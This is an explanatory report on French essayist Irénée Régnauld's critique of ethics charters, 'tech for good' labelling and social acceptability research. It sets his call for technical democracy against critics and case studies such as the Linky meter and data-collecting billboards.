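# Irénée Régnauld's critique of tech ethics, "tech for good" and social acceptability

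## Who Régnauld is and what he argues

Irénée Régnauld is a French essayist and sociologist who writes about who gets to decide on new technologies. He mainly argues that companies and governments answer public doubts about a technology with ethics, branding or consultation, none of which lets the public decide whether the technology should exist, or on what terms. He focuses his criticism on three practices. An ethics charter is a set of principles that an organisation writes for itself and no outside body can enforce. "Tech for good" is a label for companies, products and programmes that present digital technology as serving social or environmental goals. Social acceptability (*acceptabilité sociale*) is the degree to which a public will tolerate a project, and the term also covers the research and consultation that promoters use to predict or raise it. Régnauld instead wants technical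 democracy (*démocratie technique*), meaning arrangements that give citizens a say in which technologies a society develops and deploys, and how.

### From the blog to *La sommation technologique*

Régnauld has run the blog *Mais où va le web ?* ("Where is the web going?") since 2014. In 2017 he co-founded Le Mouton Numérique ("the digital sheep"), an association that publicises the social, political and environmental stakes of digital technology. He wrote about the themes of his books on the blog first. In November 2019 he wrote about the many calls for a moratorium (a temporary halt) on facial recognition, and ten days later he remarked that everyone was talking about the ethics of technology, engineers as much as civil society. He is also a doctoral student at the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences in Paris, and at INSA Rennes, an engineering school. According to the critic Hubert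 Guillaud, his doctoral research is on how software developers relate to AI.

His first book on the subject, written with Yaël Benayoun, was *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* ("Technologies everywhere, democracy nowhere", 2020). Its subtitle is a plea for technological choices to become everyone's business. The engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2020), in a review with the same title as the book, divides it into three parts. In the first, Benayoun and Régnauld attack a kind of pro-progress propaganda, the endless repetition that nobody can oppose technical change. In the second, they examine the usual responses to criticism of technology, including the call for "ethical tech", and discuss cases such as advertising billboards that collect data on passers-by. In the third, they turn to what should be done. They want citizens to recover some confidence that democracy can handle such matters,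 and to debate technologies one at a time, asking whether each will favour authoritarian or democratic tendencies. They finish with five accounts of real experiments in which citizens deliberated on technical subjects.

In 2024 Régnauld published a history of the conquest of space with Arnaud Saint-Martin, a sociologist of science and member of parliament for the left-wing party La France insoumise. Lefèvre (2026) points out in *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*, an interview for the weekly *Politis*, that the two men were already arguing in that history for more democratic control of technological choices.

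That control is the central idea of Régnauld's newest book, *La sommation technologique* (roughly, "the technological ultimatum"), published by La Fabrique on 11 September 2026. He opens it at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told leaders that nothing should slow the development of AI. He then calls this opening too convenient. The clash between Washington and Europe is dramatic, he writes, but it hides their agreement on digitising everything. The first chapter is about the French investors, executives and commentators who, in his account, are preparing a home-grown "technofascism". The second criticises his own side, and the third proposes forms of technical democracy. In the podcast episode *Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld*, Saliou (2026) presents the book as a guide to both camps for the 2027 presidential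 campaign.

Régnauld belongs to *technocritique*, the French current of thought that treats technologies as political choices open to challenge. The historian François Jarrige traced its long history in *Technocritiques* (2015), which Mabi (2016) reviewed in *Comment arrêter le progrès*. Jarrige distinguishes those who hold that techniques are neutral tools and progress is beyond question from those who see techniques as instruments of power. On this view the Luddites, the English textile workers who rose against new looms in 1811 and 1812, were reacting to mechanisation and the low-skilled work that came with it, not objecting to progress in principle. After 1945 the criticism came mostly from isolated thinkers such as Jacques Ellul and Ivan Illich, and more recently from groups such as Pièces et Main d'œuvre in Grenoble, which wrecked an official public debate on nanotechnology. Mabi's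 main regret was that Jarrige did not discuss how a society might democratically decide which artefacts it wants. Benayoun and Régnauld's book is largely an attempt to answer that question.

Régnauld is an uneasy member of the technocritical current. In the introduction to *La sommation technologique*, he announces an "internal critique" of it, aimed at critics who dream of a break with industrial modernity and at those whose only answer to AI is a halt or a moratorium, with no challenge to the capitalism that finances it. The historians Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026) replied within weeks in *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?* by returning to the current's foundations and the material side of technologies.

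### The argument, premise by premise

What follows is a reconstruction. The numbering and the wording are not Régnauld's.

1. A technology embodies a political choice.
2. Those who live with a political choice should take part in it.
3. Taking part requires that "no" be a possible answer, given before deployment.
4. Ethics charters, "tech for good" and acceptability research treat deployment as settled.

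Therefore they cannot replace democratic control.

The conclusion is only that a charter can't replace a public decision. It could still do some good, such as stopping a company from keeping data it doesn't need.

Premise 2 is ordinary democratic principle, and the people who resist it here mostly object that the public doesn't understand the subject. Deprez (2026), in *To your machines, citizens!*, reviews a book that answers this objection, Adeline Barbin's *La démocratie des techniques* (2024), in which Barbin argues for giving citizens more power over technical development so that it stays consistent with democratic values. Premise 3 is much more demanding. Without it, attending a meeting about where to put antennas would count as taking part in the decision to have them. Bortzmeyer expresses a similar idea when he describes citizens using their intelligence to accept one technology,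 hesitate over another and reject a third. Premise 4 is a claim about how charters, labels and studies work in practice, so it could hold for one charter and fail for another.

All of this depends on premise 1. If a technology were only a better or worse tool, engineers and buyers could choose it without a vote.

### Is a technology a political choice?

Régnauld stated his premise most plainly in a 2020 interview with Alternatives Économiques, during the French dispute over 5G mobile networks. He said that every technology is a matter for society because it gives material form to a political and cultural horizon. People with different political visions struggle over what a technology will be and how to deploy it, and once it is in place it confirms, and even widens, its promoters' horizon. He objected that the French state had imposed 5G from above, without consulting local elected officials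 or citizens, and had therefore chosen the technology before the country had chosen what kind of society it wanted.

Some techniques fit very badly with the standard reply that tools are neutral and only their uses are political. In her review for La Vie des idées, Barbin gives the example of genetically modified seeds that are sterile by design, so that farmers have to buy them again every year. Farmers can't avoid the annual purchase by using the seeds differently, because their dependence on the seller is part of the product. Her other example is the industrial machine of the nineteenth century, which set the rhythm of the work and was complex enough to need specialists for its repair. It made the worker an operator with little room for initiative, and would have done so even under a kind employer, though the pay might have been better.

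So a design can settle relations between people before anyone uses it. But these examples are selected, and Régnauld said *every* technology, which seems too strong. Bortzmeyer doubts that even 5G is a major question that commits the whole of society, a belief he finds among both its supporters and its opponents. The argument would probably still hold if Régnauld claimed only that some technologies, including the ones in dispute, arrange people's lives in ways that other people chose. But then somebody would have to decide which technologies call for a public decision, and whoever did so would hold a good deal of the power that Régnauld wants citizens to have.

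Régnauld holds the premise just as firmly in the 2026 introduction, where he uses it against the left-wing "accelerationists" Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams. Their manifesto proposed seizing the technical infrastructure of capitalism and redirecting it to better ends. Régnauld cites the political scientist Maxime Ouellet's answer that capitalist technology already has profit and the control of labour built into it. A change of owner would leave those in place, so the technology itself would have to change. This follows from premise 1, and it is awkward for anyone on the left who thinks public ownership would be enough.

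### "Progress cannot be stopped"

Another way to deny premise 1 is to say that nobody chooses how technology changes. If technical change follows a law of its own, voting on it makes no more sense than voting on the tides. Régnauld thinks this idea influences people mostly through stock phrases, which end debate without offering an argument.

Régnauld objects to the claims that France is behind and that people must adapt to the world as it is. In the 2020 interview he called such lines clichés that mainly give people the impression that they have no alternative. Jarrige had similarly described "adapting" as an invention of techno-optimists that lets them dismiss their critics as reactionaries. A third phrase, "progress cannot be stopped", is a main target of the 2020 book. Bortzmeyer, who agrees with this part of the book more than any other, calls such talk anti-political as well as anti-democratic.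 He also notes that the phrases contradict each other, because if France has to catch up, someone must have managed to stop progress somewhere.

Régnauld also answers by distinguishing technical progress, meaning an improvement on something that already exists, from social progress, and says the link between them is no longer clear. He distrusts forecasts too. Operators justified 5G by predicting that people would use more and more mobile data, which he compared to a self-fulfilling prophecy. On this reading, the forecast justifies a network that makes room for heavier use, and that use then proves the forecast right.

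A country that is behind its competitors is still free to decide whether to follow them, but it may be worse off if it doesn't, and a single town or firm often faces a decision that others have already made. Régnauld concedes more of this in 2026 than he did in 2020. He writes that the French are among the most active users of generative AI in the world, that critics can no longer treat it as a passing fashion, and that some city governments, including green ones, now accept data centres with a kind of fatalism. According to the publisher's summary of the book, it is vain to think that one could simply jump off the train. Pro-technology rhetoric has hardly changed since 2020. In *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, Guillaud (2026) reads the first chapter as saying that France's pro-technology commentators aim to change the climate of opinion until people believe they must embrace technology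 or disappear.

### Bortzmeyer's two objections

Bortzmeyer broadly agrees with the book, which makes his criticisms more useful than those of someone who thinks the public should stay out of the debate. He says that Benayoun and Régnauld are wrong to group very different struggles together as "anti-tech", because the people involved want different things. In his view, Amazon warehouse workers who protest about their conditions are fighting exploitation, whether or not their employer counts as a "tech" company. Uber drivers want to be recognised as employees, and opponents of Linky, the French smart electricity meter, want something else again.

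Régnauld had a reason for grouping these disputes together. In February 2020 he wrote on his blog that controversies over digital technology were multiplying, but that looking at them one by one hid a larger issue. He had also just written about software that sets employees' working hours, too often to their detriment. When a program assigns shifts, a dispute about working conditions is partly about the program. Still, Bortzmeyer seems right about the Uber drivers, who could win everything they ask for without any change to the app. Mabi had made much the same criticism of Jarrige, asking whether hackers are really the new Luddites, so such grouping may be a habit of the whole current. The objection does little to weaken premise 1, which is about technologies and not protesters, but it does weaken any suggestion that all these people are already demanding technical democracy.

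Bortzmeyer's other complaint, which bears more directly on the book's premise, is that the book sometimes treats technology as a being that acts by itself, announcing that a given technique will have certain consequences. He thinks this is dangerous because it takes the politics out again. People helped the car spread, for example, by deciding to tear up railway lines in its favour. If a technology produces its effects by itself, there are no decision-makers to hold to account, which is what believers in unstoppable progress say.

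Régnauld had already answered half of the complaint in an interview published five days before this review. He said that technologies do not come about by themselves according to laws of evolution, but are the outcome of power struggles. He even accused the promoters of 5G of technological determinism for claiming that a mobile network would bring industry back to France, when its return is a matter of political choice. He and Bortzmeyer therefore agree on where technologies come from. The interview is less useful for answering Bortzmeyer on what technologies do afterwards, because Régnauld says in it that a deployed technology confirms and widens its promoters' horizon, which is the kind of sentence Bortzmeyer dislikes.

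The gap between them is probably smaller than it looks. Bortzmeyer accepts that a technique has a logic of its own, and gives the example that nobody could run nuclear power stations as small neighbourhood operations. Similarly, once a company has decided to make a seed sterile, the sterility constrains the farmer whatever anyone intends. Premise 1 doesn't require technologies to have a will, only that some of people's choices are built into objects that then constrain other people.

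By 2026 Régnauld is more careful on this point. Guillaud reports that he rejects the idea that digital technology is inherently fascist and blames older habits of the French state, such as keeping files on people and steadily expanding police powers. The headline of his *Politis* interview also attributes to him the view that technology is not intrinsically fascist. He still sometimes writes as if technology itself acts. In the introduction to the new book, he writes that digital technologies accelerate catastrophes and militarise the rivalries between states. Bortzmeyer could object to those sentences as he did in 2020, although Régnauld names many of the ministers, investors and police forces involved in the surrounding pages.

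## Ethics charters and "tech for good"

A company uses an ethics charter to promise limits on how it will do something, and the "tech for good" label to claim that its product serves a good purpose. A firm that sells connected heating controls could publish a charter on its customers' data and also present the controls as a way to save energy, and either claim could be true without the other.

Most large French companies call their ethics document something other than a "charter". In September 2025, 22.5% of companies in the CAC 40, the main Paris share index, had an "ethics charter", 27.5% an "ethics code" and 37.5% a "code of conduct", according to a course from AUNEGe, a French association that produces online university teaching in economics and management. The title is a poor guide to the document's force. Didier (2020) notes that professional codes range from texts with no legal status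 to texts with the force of law, and that ethics committees are often only advisory. Régnauld's criticism applies best to the texts with no legal status.

*Tech for Good* (2019), a survey of French companies by the consulting firm PwC and the trade association TECH IN France, gives the promoters' definition of the label. It covers digital companies that aim to increase the common good through their products and services in four areas: greenhouse gas emissions, education, health and inequality. In the same study, the head of Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, defines the label more loosely as connected objects that serve as many people as possible, safely and with respect for human beings. His definition could include a connected light switch. TECH IN France wants the industry to agree on common criteria, partly to guard against "good washing", or claims of social benefit with little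 substance.

### How a charter changes the question

Régnauld seems to expect any contested technology to have its own ethics. He began a January 2024 blog post by remarking that space exploration has one, like other controversial fields of science and technology. In his review of the 2020 book, Bortzmeyer says such ethics is often a smokescreen, because people argue endlessly over one "ethical" detail as if the rest of the project raised no problem. He adds that every company has its charter and its ethics seminars, including those with the vilest practices.

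This could happen as follows, in more detail than the review gives. A company announces a product. Critics object to one of its features, and some also object to the product itself. The company responds to the complaint about the feature by publishing a principle, since it can do that without giving up the product. Journalists, regulators and critics then argue about whether the principle is strict enough and whether the company follows it. By the time they finish, the product is already in use and the company can say that it listened. This can happen even if nobody lies and the critics win every point they argue.

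Benayoun and Régnauld give the example of advertising billboards that capture personal data from people who walk past. People debated whether this tracking was ethical and whether it complied with data protection law. In Bortzmeyer's summary, that debate served to avoid the more basic question of whether the screens were a good idea at all, given the energy they use and the way they capture the attention of passers-by who asked for nothing. He adds that one could also question the usefulness of advertising as a whole.

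If the operator removed the sensors, the privacy objection would disappear. The other two objections would remain, because the screen would still use electricity and be just as hard to ignore. The example works well because the screen can work without collecting data. It would work less well with a facial recognition camera, because collecting data is the camera's purpose, and a strict enough rule about *how* to collect it would amount to a ban.

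The billboard debate was also partly about the law, which courts and regulators can enforce. So besides lacking enforcement, a charter covers only part of what people object to. Even if a government turned the charter into a statute, it would still not cover energy or attention.

The example shows that the wider question went unanswered, but not that the privacy debate pushed it aside. Perhaps data protection law was the only means opponents had of challenging the screens, and without it there would have been no debate. Showing that the privacy debate displaced the wider question would require some evidence that people who were ready to argue about energy and attention ended up arguing about data instead.

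Bortzmeyer treats the self-driving car as another case of ethics as distraction. In the familiar dilemma, a car must choose whose life to endanger just before a crash. This is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. He complains that Benayoun and Régnauld are distracted by the dilemma too, and give it far more attention than it deserves. Human drivers, he says, rarely have enough reliable information to weigh lives in the last instant. A car may have more information and can calculate faster, but he doubts that it would ever face such a simple, well-defined choice. Meanwhile, the discussion leaves aside the questions raised by using cars at all.

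He is probably right that the pure dilemma is rare. But engineers still have to decide how much room a car leaves a cyclist and how hard it brakes with another car close behind, and those decisions distribute risk among people every day. These are real ethical questions, and the trolley problem is a poor way to approach them. Pencolé, in *Véhicules autonomes et biais algorithmiques*, similarly argues that the usual framing of self-driving cars and biased algorithms reduces ethical reasoning to technical rationality. He proposes a richer ethics that treats technology as a set of institutions through which people act and pursue their values. If Pencolé is right, some of what Benayoun and Régnauld dislike is a fault of narrow ethics. A broader ethics could then address whether a city wants more cars, though it still wouldn't give residents a say in the answer.

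### A good purpose

The "tech for good" label shifts the discussion in a different way. The reasoning below extends Régnauld's argument and is not his own account of the label.

A company presents its product as a means to a goal that nearly everyone shares, such as cutting emissions. Anyone who objects to the product then seems to object to the goal, and has to begin by explaining that they care about the climate too. Discussion moves to how much good the product does, which is a matter for people who measure impact. People tend to stop asking whether those who would live with the product want it, and whether something else, perhaps something non-digital, would serve the goal better.

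One passage in the PwC study fits this account surprisingly well. The president of TECH IN France writes that nobody designed cloud computing, blockchain, artificial intelligence, 3D printing, connected objects or drones for the common good, yet they are now at the heart of "tech for good". Since the purpose came after the technologies, a promoter has more or less conceded that using the label means treating their existence as settled.

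But he also says that for many start-ups the social or environmental aim is the core of the business. A company founded to help disabled people get around started with that purpose rather than adding one to an existing gadget, so it would be unfair to treat it like a company that sells connected light switches. The argument against the "tech for good" label is weaker here, but it still applies, because a product can do real good and still reach people who had no say in it. The founder's motives don't settle whether those people should have had a say.

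Tisserant (2019) observes in *Digital technology for a better world?* that companies also promote the common good, at least as a corporate value, to recruit dedicated staff. Tisserant, who was then running the satellite company Kinéis, was writing as an insider. This way of recruiting may backfire, because people who took a job to do good are more likely to notice if the job doesn't let them do it.

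### AI ethics and the evidence on codes

The same argument applies to AI ethics, and others have made it independently of Régnauld. Martin (2021), in *L’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, holds that AI ethics mostly consists of guard rails that experts add after the fact, presenting the progress of AI as inevitable and giving it a varnish of social acceptability. He developed the article from a talk he gave with Maxime Ouellet, the political scientist whom Régnauld cites against the accelerationists. Martin goes much further than premise 4, the claim that such practices treat deployment as settled. He thinks a healthy relation to technology would require a form of society other than capitalism, which a reader need not accept to agree that ethics usually comes late.

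*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines what happens to ethical principles in everyday programming, using 40,079 files in which developers give standing instructions to AI coding agents, programs that write and change software with some independence. The files come from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 39.4% of them contain statements related to ethics. These rules mainly concern the people who develop the software, rarely its users or society. "Accountability" mostly means that the agent must stop and wait for human approval. "Fairness" mainly means accessibility and adaptation to different languages and regions, and the researchers found no instruction about discrimination in a close reading of 702 samples.

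A file of working instructions would be an odd place to discuss whether the software should exist, so this doesn't show that anyone is avoiding the question. It does show how much a principle can narrow when developers apply it. A member of the public who hears that developers have built "fairness" into their tools would probably not guess that it means translation.

More basically, codes may not change anyone's behaviour. Régnauld opened a May 2025 blog post with a paper on this question from the journal *AI and Ethics*. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised controlled trial with 225 IT students and professionals. They showed the experimental group a multimedia version of the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They then compared the two groups' answers to ethical dilemmas and assessments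 of their own morals, and found no statistically significant difference.

A null result from 225 people can't rule out a small effect, and survey answers are an imperfect guide to conduct at work. The code also comes from a professional association, whereas companies write their own charters. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues note that they tested only passive exposure, and they recommend research on more active kinds, which some companies have tried. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026) draws on 70 workshops in which teams practised "moral imagination" about their own work. The facilitators did not formally evaluate the outcomes, and only teams that volunteered took part. They also acknowledge that a workshop for one team cannot address the structure of the organisation around it.

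The trial supports Régnauld's argument but is slightly beside the point, because even if every programmer who saw the code of ethics had become more scrupulous, their employers would still have decided whether to deploy the technology. The admission about the workshops is more relevant because it comes from people who believe in the method and concerns who has the power to decide.

### The White House Accord

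The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a harder test, and again not one of Régnauld's. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

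The criticism applies only partly to the outside audit. A company that writes its own charter also judges whether it has kept to it, and with an outside auditor it is no longer the only judge. The value of the audit will depend on details. The companies hire the auditors, and the deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor who can publish a damning report is also much more useful to the public than one who can only send it to the board. The criticism applies more to the internal safety teams, since their members work for the company whose products they assess.

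Both measures improve enforcement, but neither gives the public any power to refuse. An auditor might find a company's controls on a model inadequate, and the company might then delay the model or fix the controls. But if the controls are adequate and the residents of a town don't want the model in their schools, the auditor has nothing to report. The billboards had the same problem.

In the opening pages of his new book, which La Fabrique put online, Régnauld recalls that Trump signed an order intended to stop the American states from regulating AI themselves. The order matters for judging the accord because the same president has tried to block the binding alternative to the companies' voluntary promises. If state legislatures would otherwise have passed laws, those promises replace a possible democratic decision, which is very close to what Régnauld objects to. If the legislatures would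 have passed nothing, an audit is a clear gain.

### What ethics can do

Principles can prepare the way for law. Kluge Corrêa, whose trial found no effect from a code, still wants ethics to inform the law. *Sobre a eficiência da ética como ferramenta de governança da inteligência artificial* calls for more regulation of the industry and its professionals, and for the law to learn from bioethics so that it can state the contributions of AI ethics in legal terms. Some evidence suggests that principles at least change what people notice. According to the review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), studies from 2019 to 2022 often found that developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. More recent studies report greater awareness, and one found that the Australian government's ethics principles had shaped what practitioners there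 knew. But practitioners also widely say that guidelines are hard to put into practice.

A charter can also help an employee who refuses a task on grounds of conscience. A manager can easily dismiss such an employee as difficult, but doing so is more awkward when the employee quotes the company's own published promise.

Boullier and Jean (2024), in *L’IA, l’éthique et la théorie des baïonnettes intelligentes*, develop this idea and want the law to back it. They start from the French doctrine of "intelligent bayonets", which they trace to a November 1944 court ruling. Under it, a soldier is not a mere bayonet, so he can't escape responsibility by saying he followed orders. The French penal code excuses a person who carries out an order from a legitimate authority, unless the act is manifestly illegal. The doctrine later spread to the civil service and then to private employment. They cite,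 for example, a group of gendarmes in Nice who refused an order in 2019 because they thought it disproportionate.

Boullier and Jean want the designers of AI systems to behave in the same way. A designer would have to find out what a system is for, how others are building the rest of it, and what else people might use it for. The designer could then challenge a superior, a shareholder or a client, citing the European Union's AI Act in support. Companies could follow recognised standards and take on responsibility collectively, but no individual could use those procedures as an excuse. Boullier and Jean say this approach would certainly have called into question OpenAI's decision to test ChatGPT by releasing it to the public.

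That decision was about whether to deploy a product. Premise 4 therefore doesn't apply to Boullier and Jean's proposal, which lets designers refuse a product entirely. The proposal avoids the premise because it relies on law and personal liability, which a charter lacks, so it isn't a counterexample to Régnauld's claim about charters. It does show that professional ethics need not treat deployment as settled.

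The proposal fits less well with the earlier premises, which require that the people who live with a technology help choose it and be able to refuse it. Boullier and Jean say that citizens can use the AI Act too, but they mainly have designers in mind. Their doctrine also covers only unlawful orders. Once the billboard's sensors comply with data protection law, it gives an engineer who thinks the street has enough screens no grounds to refuse. If an engineer does refuse, the employer can give the work to someone else. Boullier and Jean mention Timnit Gebru, a researcher who lost her post at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. If enough engineers refused together, they could probably stop a product, but they would then be deciding for a public that might have wanted it.

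## Social acceptability and how it differs from consent

Engineers who refuse, on the public's behalf, to build something have to guess what the public would want. Research on social acceptability is meant to find out, usually for the organisation that hopes to build it. Régnauld seems to have written very little about such research under that name, though he uses the phrase for his own purpose in the introduction to *La sommation technologique*. The detailed criticism comes from other French writers, and this report goes beyond his texts in connecting it with premise 4.

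### Acceptability, acceptance and consent

The vocabulary of social acceptance is now common in French politics. Hamelin (2023), in *Innovation publique et acceptation sociale*, traces its arrival to the yellow vest protests, anger over the 80 km/h speed limit and disputes over Covid-19 measures. He describes social acceptance as a collective judgement on what the state does, formed outside parliament and other official institutions.

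Acceptability is a forecast of how much people will tolerate once a project goes ahead. Acceptance is what an observer finds afterwards, when people are using the thing or have at least stopped fighting it. Consent is the act of agreeing when asked, with the option to refuse.

Triploid trout are a good example of the difference, because they have been accepted even though hardly anyone who ate one consented to the technique. Breeders give these fish three sets of chromosomes so that they grow without the complications of sexual maturity, and they make up more than 60% of the trout available in France. *L'acceptabilité sociale des projets politiques, technologiques et d'infrastructures* (Gendron, Joly and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Académie des technologies, records no major controversy about them. Fish farmers adopted the technique, and the public mostly doesn't know about it.

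Three questions clarify what consent requires. They are not Régnauld's, but they follow from premise 3, under which people must be able to say "no" before deployment.

- Who sets the question, the promoter or the people who will live with the project?
- When do those people hear it, before the decision or after?
- Can "no" stop the project?

A survey can do badly on all three and still accurately predict what people will tolerate. As Gendron and colleagues note, the Quebec Superior Court held in 2017 that social acceptability is judged by the result, not by the process promoters used to reach it, such as a public consultation.

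### The inquiry in *Z*

In 2009, the first issue of the journal *Z* included *L'art de faire avaler la pilule* ("the art of getting people to swallow the pill"), an inquiry into acceptability research by Kent and Lane, pseudonyms from the Superman comics. It begins with the sociologist Philippe Mallein, who summed up the aim as making innovations succeed. Mallein had founded a company in Grenoble in 1999 and said he had sold his method for testing innovations on consumer panels to more than 150 clients. The commercial reasoning was that about 80% of innovations fail early, so a client could save a lot of money by learning beforehand what users would think of a product.

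Mallein told them that acceptability has two levels. One concerns how people fit an innovation into their daily lives, and the other is moral and political and concerns how democracy works. He said he worked mostly on the first. Kent and Lane treat this as a way of taking the politics out of political technologies. His distinction seems fair for a telephone, which customers can choose not to buy, but it is much less helpful for a biometric gate at a school canteen, because pupils who dislike the gate still have to eat.

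Magali Bicaïs, a sociologist who spent several years in a research laboratory at France Télécom for her doctorate, was more critical. She said that researchers had stopped asking what people needed or wanted and instead asked what they would not tolerate. In the focus groups she described, about fifteen people reacted to ideas for new technologies but had no part in any decision. A former researcher, whom the article calls Lucien, said his team gathered reports and press articles on a delicate technology and made slides warning of what people were sensitive about. The team then wrote a specification that listed the "brakes" on the technology and advised on finding the "levers" to release them. When the team met reluctance about a proposed mobile phone for children under six, it had to look for the phone's good points.

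Objections sometimes changed a design. Kent and Lane mention radio tags with an off switch added, and canteens that scan the outline of a child's hand instead of a fingerprint. They call these changes camouflage for the launch. That judgment is uncharitable as a general rule, since a school that holds no fingerprints has less to misuse or lose. But the child still has to pass through a biometric gate, just as passers-by still have to walk past a billboard without sensors.

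Kent and Lane's most damaging document is an internal France Télécom research report from 2004 on focus groups about video calls and locating people by phone. The company learned from it that users' objections fade. Its writers observed that time could build trust between user and company, or could be used to manipulate users into accepting later what they found unacceptable now. Kent and Lane read this as a confession, but it could also have been a warning, because people planning a manipulation seldom call it that and the writers belonged to a social science institute.

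The article is openly hostile, and one of its main sources is anonymous. It describes an efficient system for producing agreement but also includes some evidence against that description, since acceptability reports often sat unused for months before anyone in marketing could use them.

### The Linky study

A study from Lyon shows in more detail how such research works when nobody involved is cynical. Gat (2014) wrote *Etude psychosociale* as a master's student in applied social psychology. As part of Greater Lyon's energy strategy, she examined the Linky meter and Watt & Moi, a website then still on trial that used the meter's data to show households their consumption. She interviewed seven people who had the meter, two of whom also had the website, along with five veterans of an energy-saving challenge and five people with no particular commitment to saving energy.

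The question came from the promoters' side. Gat was to measure how acceptable the devices were, find the "brakes" and "levers" (words Lucien also used), and suggest ways to make acceptance easier. Eventually she was to advise local bodies on how to act and communicate so that residents would use the devices. She also had to identify risks, so she could report bad news, but the study's stated aims did not include finding out whether residents thought they should have the meter at all.

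Gat finished her study in June 2014, before the national rollout began in December 2015. However, she gave the meter's "imminent" spread to every home as her reason for doing the study, so the interviews came after the decision.

Residents' refusal could perhaps have ended Watt & Moi, which was only a trial. For Linky, a national programme, their answers could only change the leaflets, advice and help they received. Gat defines rejection as refusing an object by finding ways around it, which is roughly all people can do once others have decided. Gat, as a student, could not have called off Linky, and Greater Lyon probably couldn't either, so this limit is not a fault in her work. But an official who later cited the study as proof that residents had agreed would be at fault.

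Gat does discuss the question "why?", but she treats it as a frame of mind that affects the chances of adoption. She draws on a psychological theory that people picture distant events in terms of values and near ones in terms of practical details. On this theory, acceptability is mainly about why one would want a thing, and acceptance is about how it works. She adds that thinking about the "why" seems to make people readier to accept something new. A resident who asks why the country needs the meter, however, wants a reason, which they might reject.

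Even finding people to interview was hard. The housing body Grand Lyon Habitat wrote to residents who had both devices, and only one agreed to talk. The organisations involved said this was because people had received too many requests. Gat then found others by cross-checking data on the internet and telephoned them, which led to one more interview. She sensibly treated the reluctance as a finding, since people who ignore a letter shouldn't be counted as willing to have a meter, even though they haven't refused one.

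Opponents who worked outside any study had more effect. According to Gendron and colleagues, France held no public debate on Linky, yet the controversy led to a compromise that greatly altered the original project. Most households got the meter, but with limits on its uses, especially some that could have helped balance electricity production and consumption. The energy regulator finds that Linky works well for billing and remote services but has not yet delivered the energy savings that were supposed to justify it. The limits the opponents won may have made the meter less useful for that purpose.

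### The case for studying acceptability

Gendron and colleagues know that the term "social acceptability" makes many people uneasy. They distinguish it from strategies for winning acceptance, and use it for the whole process by which a population welcomes, questions or rejects a project. Over more than two years they studied eleven cases, including 5G, genetically modified crops and a lithium mine. They conclude that opponents are usually defending different values or objecting to an unfair division of costs and benefits, and are not simply irrational. They also say they are not writing recommendations for decision-makers who want to push a project through.

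Research of this kind doesn't treat deployment as settled. Four of the eleven projects or policies had failed because of opposition, and the researchers wanted to know why. They also confirm much of what the critics say, finding that officials often use public participation as an instrument and that organisers tend to limit discussion to how to carry out a project when opponents want to discuss why. After a 2024 public debate on the lithium mine in the Allier, for example, the company changed the planned duration of mining and the location of a loading site but did not reconsider the mine itself.

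Their account of the proposed airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, near Nantes, complicates the idea that a vote would settle the matter. In June 2016, 55% of those who voted in the surrounding department supported the airport, on a turnout of 51%. The government still abandoned it in January 2018, after years of lawsuits and an occupation of the site, and after mediators had found a workable alternative. Opponents had disputed the boundaries of the electorate, the wording of the question and the information given to voters. Their complaint about who had set the question was reasonable, but most voters had still supported the airport.

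Gendron and colleagues conclude that such a vote mainly measures how divided people are. They find that, for infrastructure, the outcome depends largely on whether opponents can block the work. This description is probably accurate, but it doesn't establish who *should* decide, because a group may be able to block a project without having a better claim to decide than the people who wanted it.

Noury and Seguin (2021), in *Participation et construction de l'acceptabilité sociale*, an article from the French agricultural and environmental research institute INRAE, concede even more, saying that some participation is closer to manipulation than to joint design. They use the same phrase about swallowing the pill as the title in *Z*, and describe two projects that began as acceptability problems and became something better.

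In Brie, east of Paris, researchers had developed artificial wetlands that filter nitrates and pesticides out of farm water. In 2010 they and their local partners picked thirteen sites on farmland and only then began talking to the farmers, who worried about losing productive land and maintaining the ponds. In 2017 a new project started from the pollution problem instead of the wetlands. It brought in elected officials, anglers, hunters and environmental groups as well as farmers. For a year the participants compared scenarios that included changes in farming practice, with wetlands as one of several possible answers.

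The other project concerned the reuse of treated wastewater in the Luberon, in the south-east. The regional water agency had called for such projects to make up for France's "lag" behind other Mediterranean countries, a justification Régnauld would recognise. A website and a public meeting about reuse attracted very few people. The team then changed the subject to drought and took a game to local events. Players acted as mayors and farmers sharing a shrinking river. They could reuse wastewater, but they also argued about whether to use less water in the first place.

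Both projects improved the question and asked it before anyone had committed to a solution. They did less well at giving participants the power to say no. Noury and Seguin describe discussions but report no decision that the participants made or blocked. In the Luberon, the reuse of wastewater was still hypothetical, so it was easy to keep the choice open.

Premise 4 therefore applies fully to the focus groups that Bicaïs described, the Linky part of Gat's study and the first project in Brie. It doesn't apply to the work of Gendron and colleagues or to the later discussions in Brie and the Luberon. A government could still misuse any of these by presenting it as a public decision. The premise applies only weakly to market research on an ordinary product that people are free not to buy.

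### Making withdrawal acceptable

Régnauld uses the term himself in the introduction that La Fabrique put online, where one of his questions for the left is how to think about the social acceptability of withdrawing from some technologies, given that people may find them indispensable in everyday life. In a footnote, he reports the journalist Philippe Vion-Dury's distinction between critics who say that a system doesn't work or that people won't accept using it, and critics who object to it on grounds of justice, autonomy or the good life. Régnauld thinks that part of the first kind of criticism has already failed for AI, because so many people use it. He doesn't treat this use as consent, since he also describes digital services as imposed on people through their interfaces.

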